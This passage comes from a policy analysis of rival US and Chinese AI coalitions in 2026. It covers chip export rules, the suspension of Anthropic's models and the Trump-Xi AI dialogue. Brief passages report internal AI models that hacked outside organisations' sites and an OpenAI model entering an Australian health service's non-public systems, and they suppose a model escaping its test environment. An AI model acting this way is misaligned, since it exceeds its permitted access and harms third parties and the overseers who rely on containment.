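Software moves between the blocs more easily than hardware. Chinese companies publish many of their models openly, and a developer in a Pax Silica country can download one without asking either government. American officials and companies also accuse Chinese developers of large-scale "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. Beijing rejects the accusation. If it is true, Chinese developers are acquiring American capabilities despite the restrictions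 on chips.

This weakens the idea of two technologically isolated blocs, but it does not necessarily make a pause easier. A bloc leader that cannot keep its models' abilities from spreading would find it harder to stop a partner from building on them. Open models would also remain available after a pause began. Hardware would be easier to control, so how firmly the chip-making countries are tied to their bloc matters more than how many countries have signed on to either one.

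Domestic politics can also weaken a coalition. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. A government under such pressure might delay or withdraw from a project even if it valued the American alliance.

The coalitions also appear to be hardening. The Pax Silica declaration did not ban other memberships, but within a year Washington was publicly demanding that partners choose, and ten governments had begun to coordinate on technology security. Experts told the Associated Press that countries may be losing the chance to choose freely between the two powers. If Washington enforced its demand by withholding chips or investment from countries because they belonged to WAICO, leaving the Chinese organization would become a condition of access to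 American technology, even though the declaration does not require it.

On present evidence, WAICO is too loose to be a rigid bloc. Pax Silica is loose at its edges and tighter among the American allies at its center, mainly because of defense ties and technology that its declarations did not create. Countries hedging between Washington and Beijing have no frontier programs that could break a pause today, but some, such as Kazakhstan, will host large data centers that inspectors would need to access. A government on good terms with both capitals could admit inspectors from each more easily than one that had been forced to choose.

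## Using access to chips and frontier models to win partners

Neither Pax Silica nor the World AI Cooperation Organization promises to defend its members, so the country leading each bloc has to attract partners with something else. The United States mostly offers access to advanced chips and the strongest AI models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, has made the best-known case for building a coalition this way.

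### The entente proposal

In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies. They would first secure their own supply chain, expand AI quickly, and deny rivals chips and chipmaking equipment. They would then use their lead to build military superiority (the "stick"), while offering a share in AI's benefits (the "carrot") to any country that supported the coalition's strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they would do better to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

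The plan relies on countries bandwagoning for gain, as Schweller described. But Walt's theory suggests that some of the countries the coalition hopes to attract may balance against it instead, because openly seeking military superiority increases both its offensive capability and the suspicion that it means to use that capability.

Amodei compared this incentive to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that shared civilian nuclear technology. That precedent is not entirely encouraging, since India joined neither Cold War bloc and made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water.

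In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei described keeping chips, chip-making tools and data centers from the Chinese Communist Party as "perhaps the most important single action we can take". He thought China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and expected the critical period for building powerful AI to fall within those years. He was skeptical of most international cooperation on AI, but made an exception for preventing biological attacks, which even dictatorships fear. He also wanted an international taboo on using AI for repression.

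*Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Amodei published in June 2026, described the coalition in more detail. Members would share chips and manufacturing equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules, reject AI-powered repression and defend each other "with AI and from adversaries' AI". The promise of mutual defense would make the coalition a full alliance, unlike Pax Silica. Democracies would join first, followed by other countries willing to meet the coalition's standards and, ideally, the whole world.

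This version leaves more room for restraint than the first. Amodei wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, and thinks the strongest systems may one day need stricter rules because they resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials". A coalition that controlled the chip supply would also be well placed to enforce a pause. But its members would have joined to get and stay ahead of China, and a pause agreed with China would stop them from extending their lead.

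Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), a Chinese critique, argues that the proposals suit Anthropic's interests. Mandatory testing would burden smaller competitors more than Anthropic, which already does it, and a coalition aimed at China could improve the company's strained relations with the Trump administration. The proposals do suit Anthropic, but that doesn't show they are wrong. The critique also notes that Anthropic depends on customers around the world, some of whom it could lose in a divided market.

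### Two objections to seeking a lead

In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark (2024) accepts that AI could be as powerful as Amodei expects, but denies that anyone could safely win the race to build it. Tegmark, an MIT physicist who also leads AI safety research, expects AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks to arrive before anyone knows how to control it. He argues that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either finishes.

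On Tegmark's view, racing alone, racing together and pausing alone are almost equally bad in the payoff formula given earlier. A leader then needs almost no trust in its rival to pause, because it loses little even if the rival cheats. Amodei agrees that people could lose control of AI but thinks they can avoid it, and he also fears a lasting global dictatorship if China gets ahead. They therefore disagree mostly about which disaster is more likely. Nobody can measure either probability well, and someone who rates the two dangers about equally could reasonably choose either policy.

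Tegmark instead proposes that the United States and China each adopt safety standards out of self-interest. The standards would allow controllable AI tools but hold back general systems until their developers can show that the systems are safe. The two governments would then press other countries to do the same. This resembles the superpowers' approach to nuclear proliferation, except that the two governments would first have to restrain their own companies. The plan also assumes that regulators can tell a controllable tool from a general system, which is hard when companies sell one model for nearly every purpose.

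In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) object that a state that saw a rival seeking dominance through AI would have reason to sabotage the project, even if the rival could control what it built. The state could begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks on training runs and, at the extreme, bomb data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it can keep the peace. They still want the United States to compete and keep chips away from dangerous users, but they advise against an all-out bid for a monopoly.

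Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument about preventive attack. A coalition faces a further problem because some of the data centers would be on partners' territory. A Gulf state that hosted a large American training run could become a target in a conflict it did not start, much as Japan feared in the 1950s because of its American bases. Sharing computing power might therefore increase a partner's fear of entrapment. The size of the increase depends on whether sabotage would work, which is uncertain. An attacker would have to find the decisive project in time, and damaging one data center might only delay the project.

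### From ranked access to export packages

The Biden administration came closest to ranking countries by their access to chips. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy advanced chips almost freely. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China, could expect to be refused. Most other countries were limited to about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. A government in this middle group could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on technology security, so the rule explicitly offered countries more chips in exchange for aligning with the United States.

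The ranking also applied to companies. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, explained that companies from the United States and certain allied countries could obtain a single authorization to build data centers almost anywhere. Those based elsewhere could seek only a narrower, national authorization.

Israel, Singapore, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were all in the middle group. They are five of the ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026, so the rule would have ranked some of Washington's most active AI partners below Belgium and Norway.

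The rule never took practical effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), industry and partner governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration formally repealed most of it eighteen months later.

The new administration preferred to sell American AI abroad. An executive order of July 2025 created a program to export it in complete packages that include chips, data center equipment, models and applications. Groups of companies propose packages for particular countries, and the government can support them with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. Supporters expect a country that builds its AI industry on American products to find it expensive to switch to Chinese ones.

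Washington also relaxed its rules for China itself. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule ended the presumption that the government would refuse licenses to sell China certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, and began case-by-case review. Amodei opposed such sales. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published the same month, he compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings.

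### The chip rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them. In May 2026 BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a license to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even in another country. But a Chinese company could still rent time on chips that someone else owned. On November 16, BIS issued a rule to limit such rentals, and it took effect three days later.

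Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on), or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Meta used 16,000 H100s to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, so the rule covers data centers much too small for frontier training. Data centers that share their work count as one. Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a license.

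BIS wants to prevent these countries' companies from using American chips "to train advanced SI [super intelligence] models", according to a passage of the rule quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). There is an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

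Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass them on. Much of this concern comes from the case of Megaspeed, which ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes. The Singapore-based company has provided Chinese companies with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia, and American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

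The list of five includes members of both blocs. Singapore was an original signer of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before BIS announced the rule. Indonesia and Brazil are founding members of the Chinese-led organization. All three now face the same license requirement. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule restored older license requirements for several groups of countries, including Qatar and the UAE, which also signed the San Francisco Declaration. Washington has told governments that they cannot belong to both coalitions, but its most important chip rule of the year gave more weight to smuggling risk than to membership.

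One large exception for the five countries lets exporters ship to companies headquartered in the United States without a license if they file regular reports. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. Malaysia still gets computing power nearby, but Washington keeps more control over it. Like the proposed Silicon Highway, the reports would also add to Washington's record of where chips are.

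BIS (2026) still describes the United States as committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commerce. The same rule allows penalties, including import restrictions and new license requirements, against countries that tolerate evasion. Singapore was reviewing the rule a day after its announcement, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). It is too early to know whether any of the five will move closer to Washington to get better terms or look for other suppliers.

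The administration also had China in mind. The rule came out on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet President Xi. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed restrictions connected with Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the administration sometimes adjusts access to protect its relations with China rather than with its partners. A government willing to do that might also accept some unhappiness among partners to get a pause, but those partners would have less reason to rely on its promises.

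### Access to models

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw access to it within hours, which isn't possible with chips. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this an escalation in the use of export controls. Fudan University explains that the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not easily separate users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

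According to Anthropic, the government was concerned about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that other companies' models had the same capability. The order applied to allies and rivals alike, so British and Japanese customers lost access to the models along with Chinese ones. Amodei had published his proposal to share AI's benefits within a trusted coalition the day before, according to Fudan University's dating of the proposal.

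This shows that model access is, for now, a poor way to reward partners. Washington would need a way to cut off some countries without cutting off others, and companies would need to know who their users are. The companies could build systems for this, and Greenberg Traurig suggests that AI developers consider internal controls to check nationality. But an ally that has lost access once will want assurances before it lets its hospitals or armed forces depend on an American model.

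China's main offer, by contrast, is models that anyone can download. Beijing cannot take such a model back, so it gains little leverage over its users. China benefits because other countries depend less on the United States. An official who fears another June 12 can keep a Chinese model in reserve.

If Beijing restricted its strongest models, it could offer them selectively and threaten to withdraw them, as Washington can, but it would lose much of its claim to be the more open partner. Some restriction would help a pause, but reserving the best models for China's friends would help less than stopping companies from building better ones.

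### Does access create alignment?

In *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt found that military and economic aid seldom created an alliance by itself. States usually gave aid to countries that already shared an enemy with them, so large flows of aid were more often a result of alignment than its cause. Aid could strengthen a partnership, but it gave the supplier little control. Egypt, for example, relied heavily on Soviet weapons after 1955, but it expelled its Soviet military advisers in 1972 and had aligned with the United States by the end of the decade.

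In Walt's account, aid gives a supplier leverage only if the recipient has no good alternative and needs the supplier more than the supplier needs it. The supplier must also care at least as much as the recipient about the issue in dispute, and be politically free to cut the aid off.

American chips meet the first condition fairly well, since Amodei estimates that China is several years behind in producing comparable chips in quantity. American models meet it less well because Chinese open models are available. The second condition holds for Kazakhstan or Qatar but not for every partner. Washington wants the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China, and ABC News reports that one Senate proposal would compel allies to match American restrictions. The proposal suggests that these allies don't depend on the United States in every respect.

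The third condition is the hardest to meet if a partner has to choose between the blocs. Kazakhstan will probably care more about its relationship with its neighbor China than Washington cares about Kazakhstan's membership in one organization. On the fourth condition, Washington is fairly free to act. The administration issued the November rule without first inviting public comment. But companies lose money when the government blocks a sale, and their protests helped to end the tiered rule of 2025.

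Access to AI also differs from the aid that Walt studied, because most partners pay for it. A government that buys American chips may see itself as a customer and feel no obligation to support American foreign policy. But it may also build an industry around those chips, which could tie it to the United States more firmly than a gift of tanks would.

The short record so far supports Walt more than Amodei. Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea had defense treaties with Washington long before they joined its AI coalition. Singapore, India, Israel, Qatar and the UAE joined after the Trump administration had dropped the caps on their chip purchases. This is weak evidence that access to chips won them over, because the administration dropped the caps for every country in the middle group, including many that joined neither coalition. These five also had older ties with Washington, and some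 had neighbors to worry about.

A better test would be a country that had no security reason to prefer either side, changed its policy to get chips, and kept the new policy when a rival supplier appeared. None of these cases clearly fits. Access may still help sway an undecided country, and the prospect of losing it may discourage a partner from leaving, but it probably can't hold together a coalition whose members disagree about who threatens them.

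### Who has frontier AI to share

Only a country near the frontier can offer this kind of access. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal calls the AI world "currently bipolar", with the United States and China dominant. Segal counts forty notable American models in 2024, fifteen Chinese and three European. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters, China had 15 percent and all other countries together had 10 percent.

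On those figures, the United States had five times as much computing power as China. In 1950 its economic output was about three times the Soviet Union's, yet most scholars call the Cold War bipolar. China also has strengths that chip counts don't measure. It trains nearly half of the world's top AI researchers, although many go to work in the United States. Amodei, who would like China to be further behind, ranks it second to the United States in AI capabilities and considers it the country most likely to overtake the United States.

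The figures are about a year and a half old, and both countries have built a great deal since then. Counts of notable models are a poor measure of how good the best one is. If the chip figures count clusters by location, they also leave out the chips Chinese companies were renting abroad. The November rule will reduce that uncounted share if it works.

Other countries hope to become a third pole. Segal lists the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as middle powers seeking an advantage in part of the industry, such as chips, energy or talent. They could fall further behind if frontier models keep needing enormous computing power and AI begins to speed up its own development. Amodei expects each generation of AI to help build the next, which could let the leader pull away even from China and leave a single pole.

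A few very large companies also control the frontier models. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on nondefense AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Segal thinks these companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or regulation. But Anthropic's response to the government's order of June 12 suggests that they are not independent poles. The order told Anthropic to stop serving foreigners, and the company suspended service to all users. Segal thinks the Chinese Communist Party clearly controls China's companies.

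The system has two poles in training frontier models, with the United States considerably stronger than China. It has more poles in chipmaking, because neither country can produce the best chips without help. American companies design the leading chips, but Taiwan manufactures most of them with Dutch and Japanese equipment. The advantages that Glenn Snyder saw in bipolar systems therefore apply to partners that only use AI, but less to those that supply the industry.

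### If better models stop coming

When a pause began, partners could keep using existing models and, in most cases, their existing chips. They would lose the improvement they had expected, and that loss would vary with what they had received.

| What the partner has | Can the leader withdraw it? | What a pause would change |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it owns | Not easily, though the leader can stop future deliveries | Large clusters would need inspection, and new deliveries might need limits |
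| Use of a model that an American company runs | Yes, within hours | The current model could stay, but no stronger one would follow |
| A downloaded open model | No | Nothing at first, but the partner would have to stop building a more capable version |
| A data center run by an American company on its territory | Largely, through the company | Inspectors would need the host government's permission |

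A leader could soften the disappointment by offering more of what already exists, such as cheaper access to current models and help using them. It could also point out that the other bloc had stopped too, so a partner that joined for an advantage over its neighbor would not fall behind. This would probably satisfy many governments that want AI for ordinary economic purposes, since they have not yet made full use of current models. Extra chips would be riskier compensation, because a partner with enough of them could use them for forbidden training.

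Governments that joined for military reasons would be harder to satisfy. Amodei's coalition promises its members protection against adversaries' AI, and a partner close to China might see a halt as the end of that promise. It would have to trust that China had stopped and that Washington would still defend it by other means. West Germany had similar doubts when the United States gave up the NATO nuclear fleet to reach an agreement with Moscow.

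Partners would also have trouble telling a pause from exclusion. In both cases, an American official would announce that stronger models were unavailable for safety reasons. After June 2026, a foreign government could reasonably suspect that American laboratories were still improving their models and keeping the results at home. To keep its coalition together, Washington might have to show its partners some of the evidence it showed to Chinese inspectors.

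## The US–China talks on AI in 2026

The United States and China began official talks on AI in 2026, though they are a long way from inspecting each other's laboratories. President Trump and President Xi met three times, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, but neither promised to slow development.

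### From Beijing to Washington

Trump's visit to Beijing on May 13–15 was the first by an American president in nine years (Fudan CGAIG, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*, 2026). Trump and Xi agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments (Tsinghua CISS, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*). Officials from the two countries had met to discuss AI in Geneva in 2024, but that meeting stalled. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites the stalled meeting as a reason to send technical experts along with senior officials this time.

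The two sides wanted different things from the earlier talks. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a specialized channel for managing risk, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China seemed to treat them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like past talks on climate. If Beijing still sees them this way, a dispute over another issue could end the AI dialogue. In August 2022, China suspended climate talks with the United States because House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan.

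The 2026 talks tied AI closely to trade. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and discussed both subjects with Chinese officials on the weekend before the September summit. He called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). The American delegation proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

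The subject had become more urgent over the summer. In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their internal models had hacked other organizations' sites. Both companies paused training on new models, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington. The leaders had already agreed in May to hold talks, but the incidents gave officials something specific to discuss.

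The two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel at the end of Xi's visit to Washington on September 24–26. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

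### What each government announced

The White House published its summary late on Friday, September 25, and the Chinese State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both. The passages are so similar that officials probably negotiated the sentences together, but the terms differ.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
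|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |

The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese passage uses "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless in an agreement to talk, but it would make a pause on "super intelligence" ambiguous. The pause would cover all AI in the White House's sense of the term, but only systems that nobody has yet built in the usual sense. Negotiators would have to define the pause by something measurable, such as the computing power used in training.

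Neither passage commits anyone to limit AI development, and American officials quickly ruled out anything more ambitious. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China spoke more warmly of the talks but also emphasized progress over restraint. On September 28 it called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

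Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on November 10. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. China's public summary listed none of these topics. They may have been topics that only Washington wanted to discuss, or Beijing may have preferred to say less.

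### A channel without known procedures

The channel is supposed to let either government quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. But the governments have not said publicly who would staff it, which incidents would qualify, or what the government receiving a warning should do next. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) made this point on November 17, nearly two months after the announcement. The governments may have settled some of these details in private.

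Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, compares the channel with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He warns that without shared criteria for reporting and responding to incidents, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an experimental American model broke out of its test environment and entered a Chinese company's network, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and would have to decide whether to believe an American message that nobody had ordered it. That would be easier if the two governments had already agreed on what such a message should contain and how to check it.

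IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* had proposed a fuller arrangement, in which the two sides would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, agree on procedures for notifying each other, and consult after an incident. The September agreement provides for a dialogue and a channel, but no definitions have appeared in public.

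It is also unclear whether the session due in November took place. EconoTimes found no separate date for it as of November 17, and neither government appears to have since reported holding it. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the session may have been postponed. Bessent had said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, so the two governments might also count the leaders' conversation there as the promised exchange.

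The channel could still be useful for a pause. The parties would need to ask each other about suspicious activity before alleging cheating, and a working channel would give them a place to do it. It would not verify anything, however, because each government decides what to report about its own models.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed super intelligence and shared a strong interest in it. "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," he said, but added that they had not gone into what "minimum" meant. Trump's description of what both men thought is thin evidence of an agreement, though BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports one.

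The Chinese account is different. Xinhua's *Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump, appelant aux efforts continus* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks, and should ensure that AI always remains under human control. It presents this as Xi's own view of what should happen, but it does report one agreement between the two sides, to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" in their relationship, a phrase they had adopted in May. It is unclear whether the plan will cover AI.

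The meeting left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The two leaders then met Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, for about 70 minutes in the first summit of the three countries. Putin told reporters that they had discussed the opportunities and threats of AI, according to the Russian parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026). Jamaica Gleaner's *Trump, Xi and Putin meet without breakthroughs* (2026) lists the results as shared wishes to change the United Nations, increase fossil fuel refining and limit the International Criminal Court's power. AI was not among them. A week later Putin said that AI had also been a focus of the wider Asia-Pacific summit, as the Russian news agency Prime (2026) reported, but he meant cooperation in applying it, including in social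 services.

Trump had opened the three-way meeting by talking about reducing nuclear weapons, and a pause in AI development may face a similar difficulty. China has little motive to accept limits on an arsenal of just over 600 warheads when the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. It is also behind in AI, so Beijing might see a pause as a way to preserve an American lead, just as Churchill's naval holiday would have prolonged Britain's. But a pause would also keep the United States from pulling further ahead. Which matters more to Chinese leaders probably depends on whether they expect to catch up.

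Trump and Xi may discuss AI again in December, when NCUSCR (*Summarizing Shenzhen*, 2026) expects them to meet at the G20 summit.

### The arguments over a pause

At a public event on September 8, Bessent gave the simplest American argument against a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In the earlier payoff formula, this is a claim about p, the probability that the rival will also pause. It leaves open whether a joint pause would be better than a race. In principle, convincing evidence that China would pause could therefore answer the objection.

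A Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States, and then neither country would pause even if both wanted to. The Center for American Progress advised American negotiators to ask China outright whether it was open to slowing development. It acknowledged that Bessent's remark could mean either that Chinese cooperation might change the American position or that the United States would refuse anyway.

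Trump's own statements support the second reading. After the September summit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen, on the same day he spoke of minimum guardrails, he said, "I oppose strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI." Better verification would not address this concern with staying ahead, because a leader who would rather race alone would do so even if he trusted the other side to hold back. His remarks are still compatible with incident alerts and the testing of new models, which the United States could accept without losing its lead.

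Xi's call for human control is only slightly more favorable to a pause. He had already made it in July, at the launch of China's own coalition. A government could pursue human control by halting development or by testing models more carefully while development continued. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, cited by the think tank, notes that people in China also define "loss of control" in many ways.

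A post by the state broadcaster CCTV before the September talks was more specific about what Beijing might want. Its two principles were that the two sides should distinguish a "genuine security threat" from ordinary technological competition, and that the United States should first show that any rules would bind its own companies. The post proposed joint testing and possible regulation of capabilities that could cause serious harm, but it was also partly an attack on Anthropic.

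The Center for American Progress thinks that the United States already largely meets the second condition. Several states are investigating OpenAI, Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers from January 2028, and the federal government has delayed or restricted the release of some American models. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the investigations may end without action and the audits are more than a year away. Washington also keeps its rules for releasing models secret, so Chinese officials cannot check how strictly it applies them.

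The think tank argues more broadly that the two countries can discuss "pacing", or deliberately moderating the speed of development, without trusting each other, as long as both see how severe the danger is. It suggests that the Chinese Communist Party may fear a rogue model from a hurried American laboratory more than one from its own companies, and would want to prevent the chaos such a model could cause in China. This is a guess, though a plausible one. The two governments can start talks without trust, but they could pause without it only if each believed that it would gain little by racing alone, and Trump does not seem to believe that.

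Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress proposed five steps the two governments could take toward pacing. The governments have taken one, at least formally.

| Proposed step | What is publicly known by early December |
|---|---|
| A "red phone" for urgent AI safety concerns | Agreed in September, without published procedures |
| A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require slowing down | No sign of one |
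| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with no announced mandate to discuss pacing |
| A joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public | No sign of one, though Bessent expected an exchange of testing practices |
| A joint statement by the two presidents on the risk of losing control | No sign of one, though each has spoken separately about safety |

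The second step matters most for a pause. If the two governments agreed in advance on what danger would justify a pause, they could commit to stopping later without stopping now. Each might find that easier to accept while it still hoped the danger would never arise. But they would also have to agree on who decides whether the threshold has been reached, and a government close to a breakthrough would have a motive to deny that it had been.

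Several specialists favor less ambitious talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest exchange of technical practices rather than an arms-control deal. They would keep export controls, policy on open models and Chinese access to American models out of the talks. A Chinese scholar cited in the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrow projects such as joint exercises and agreed terminology. The two governments have followed this advice more closely than the advice to discuss pacing.

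The modest approach is easier to sustain because neither side has to give up anything it values, but it is slow. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the process would take at least one to two years, starting with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology, and might later cover self-improving AI. Building up slowly is reasonable for someone who expects self-improving AI after that time or not at all, but anyone who expects it sooner will think the talks are starting with the wrong topics.

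### Talks between growing coalitions

The coalitions expanded throughout these talks. Dozens of governments joined one or the other between the Beijing and Washington summits, and in October the US publicly demanded that governments choose. The San Francisco Declaration and the new chip restrictions came in the week before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The leaders still kept meeting. Rival blocs therefore do not rule out cooperation between rivals, at least when it is as limited as this.

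Some Chinese commentators went further and argued that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai (Asia Times, 2026). This explanation flatters Beijing, and the dates count against it, since the two leaders had agreed to the dialogue two months before the signing in Shanghai.

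A general improvement in relations explains the talks better. At the same meetings, the two governments also discussed tariff cuts on about $60 billion of trade, more Chinese purchases of American farm goods, and an extension of their trade truce. Both leaders wanted the meetings to go well.

Glenn Snyder's theory would have predicted that the leaders of two blocs could talk without losing their partners. The US–China talks fit that prediction, but they are a weak test of it because they have barely harmed the partners, none of which has lost chips, models or protection as a result. In 1912 Britain could offer Germany colonial concessions without upsetting France, but not neutrality, and the AI talks resemble the colonial concessions.

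Taiwan could be a harder test. Xi raised it with Trump in Shenzhen and, according to Xinhua, warned that the United States had to act properly to avoid a major setback in relations. Xinhua lists this warning separately from his remarks on AI, and there is no evidence that he linked the two. If he did link them, the talks would face the same difficulty that the demand for neutrality created in 1912.

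The talks also do not prove that the coalitions are harmless, since the talks might have produced more if neither country had been recruiting partners for a competition. But when Bessent and Trump gave reasons for not pausing, they cited China's expected refusal and America's lead, and did not mention allies. This is only modest evidence that partners matter less than the rivalry, because officials do not always give their real reasons in public.

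The September texts give the partners no role in the dialogue or the channel, and how they felt about being left out is unclear. EconoTimes and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, quote no partner government on the subject, but neither set out to survey them, so the lack of recorded objections should not be read as consent. Partners may have had little reason to object to talks that required nothing of them, or they may have complained privately. Nicolson's fears about French and Russian reactions in 1912, for example, are known mainly from letters that became public later.

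Russia, which belongs to China's coalition, came closest to being included in the talks. Putin discussed AI only briefly with the US and Chinese leaders in Shenzhen. The United States was the only member of Pax Silica to take part in that meeting.

Some partners have a direct interest in the incidents reported through the channel. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia is an original signer of Pax Silica, but the incident channel links only Washington and Beijing. Australia would have to learn of a similar incident through other arrangements, even if the incident affected its own systems.

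The Center for American Progress expects Washington to consult its allies before seriously considering joint testing or restrictions with China. It also suggests that a first conversation with Beijing could inform those consultations. Talking to Beijing first would let American officials learn what China might accept before asking allies to accept it too. But the allies would then join the discussion after the United States and China had begun to shape the terms.

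## Proposed agreements to halt frontier AI, and who would have to join

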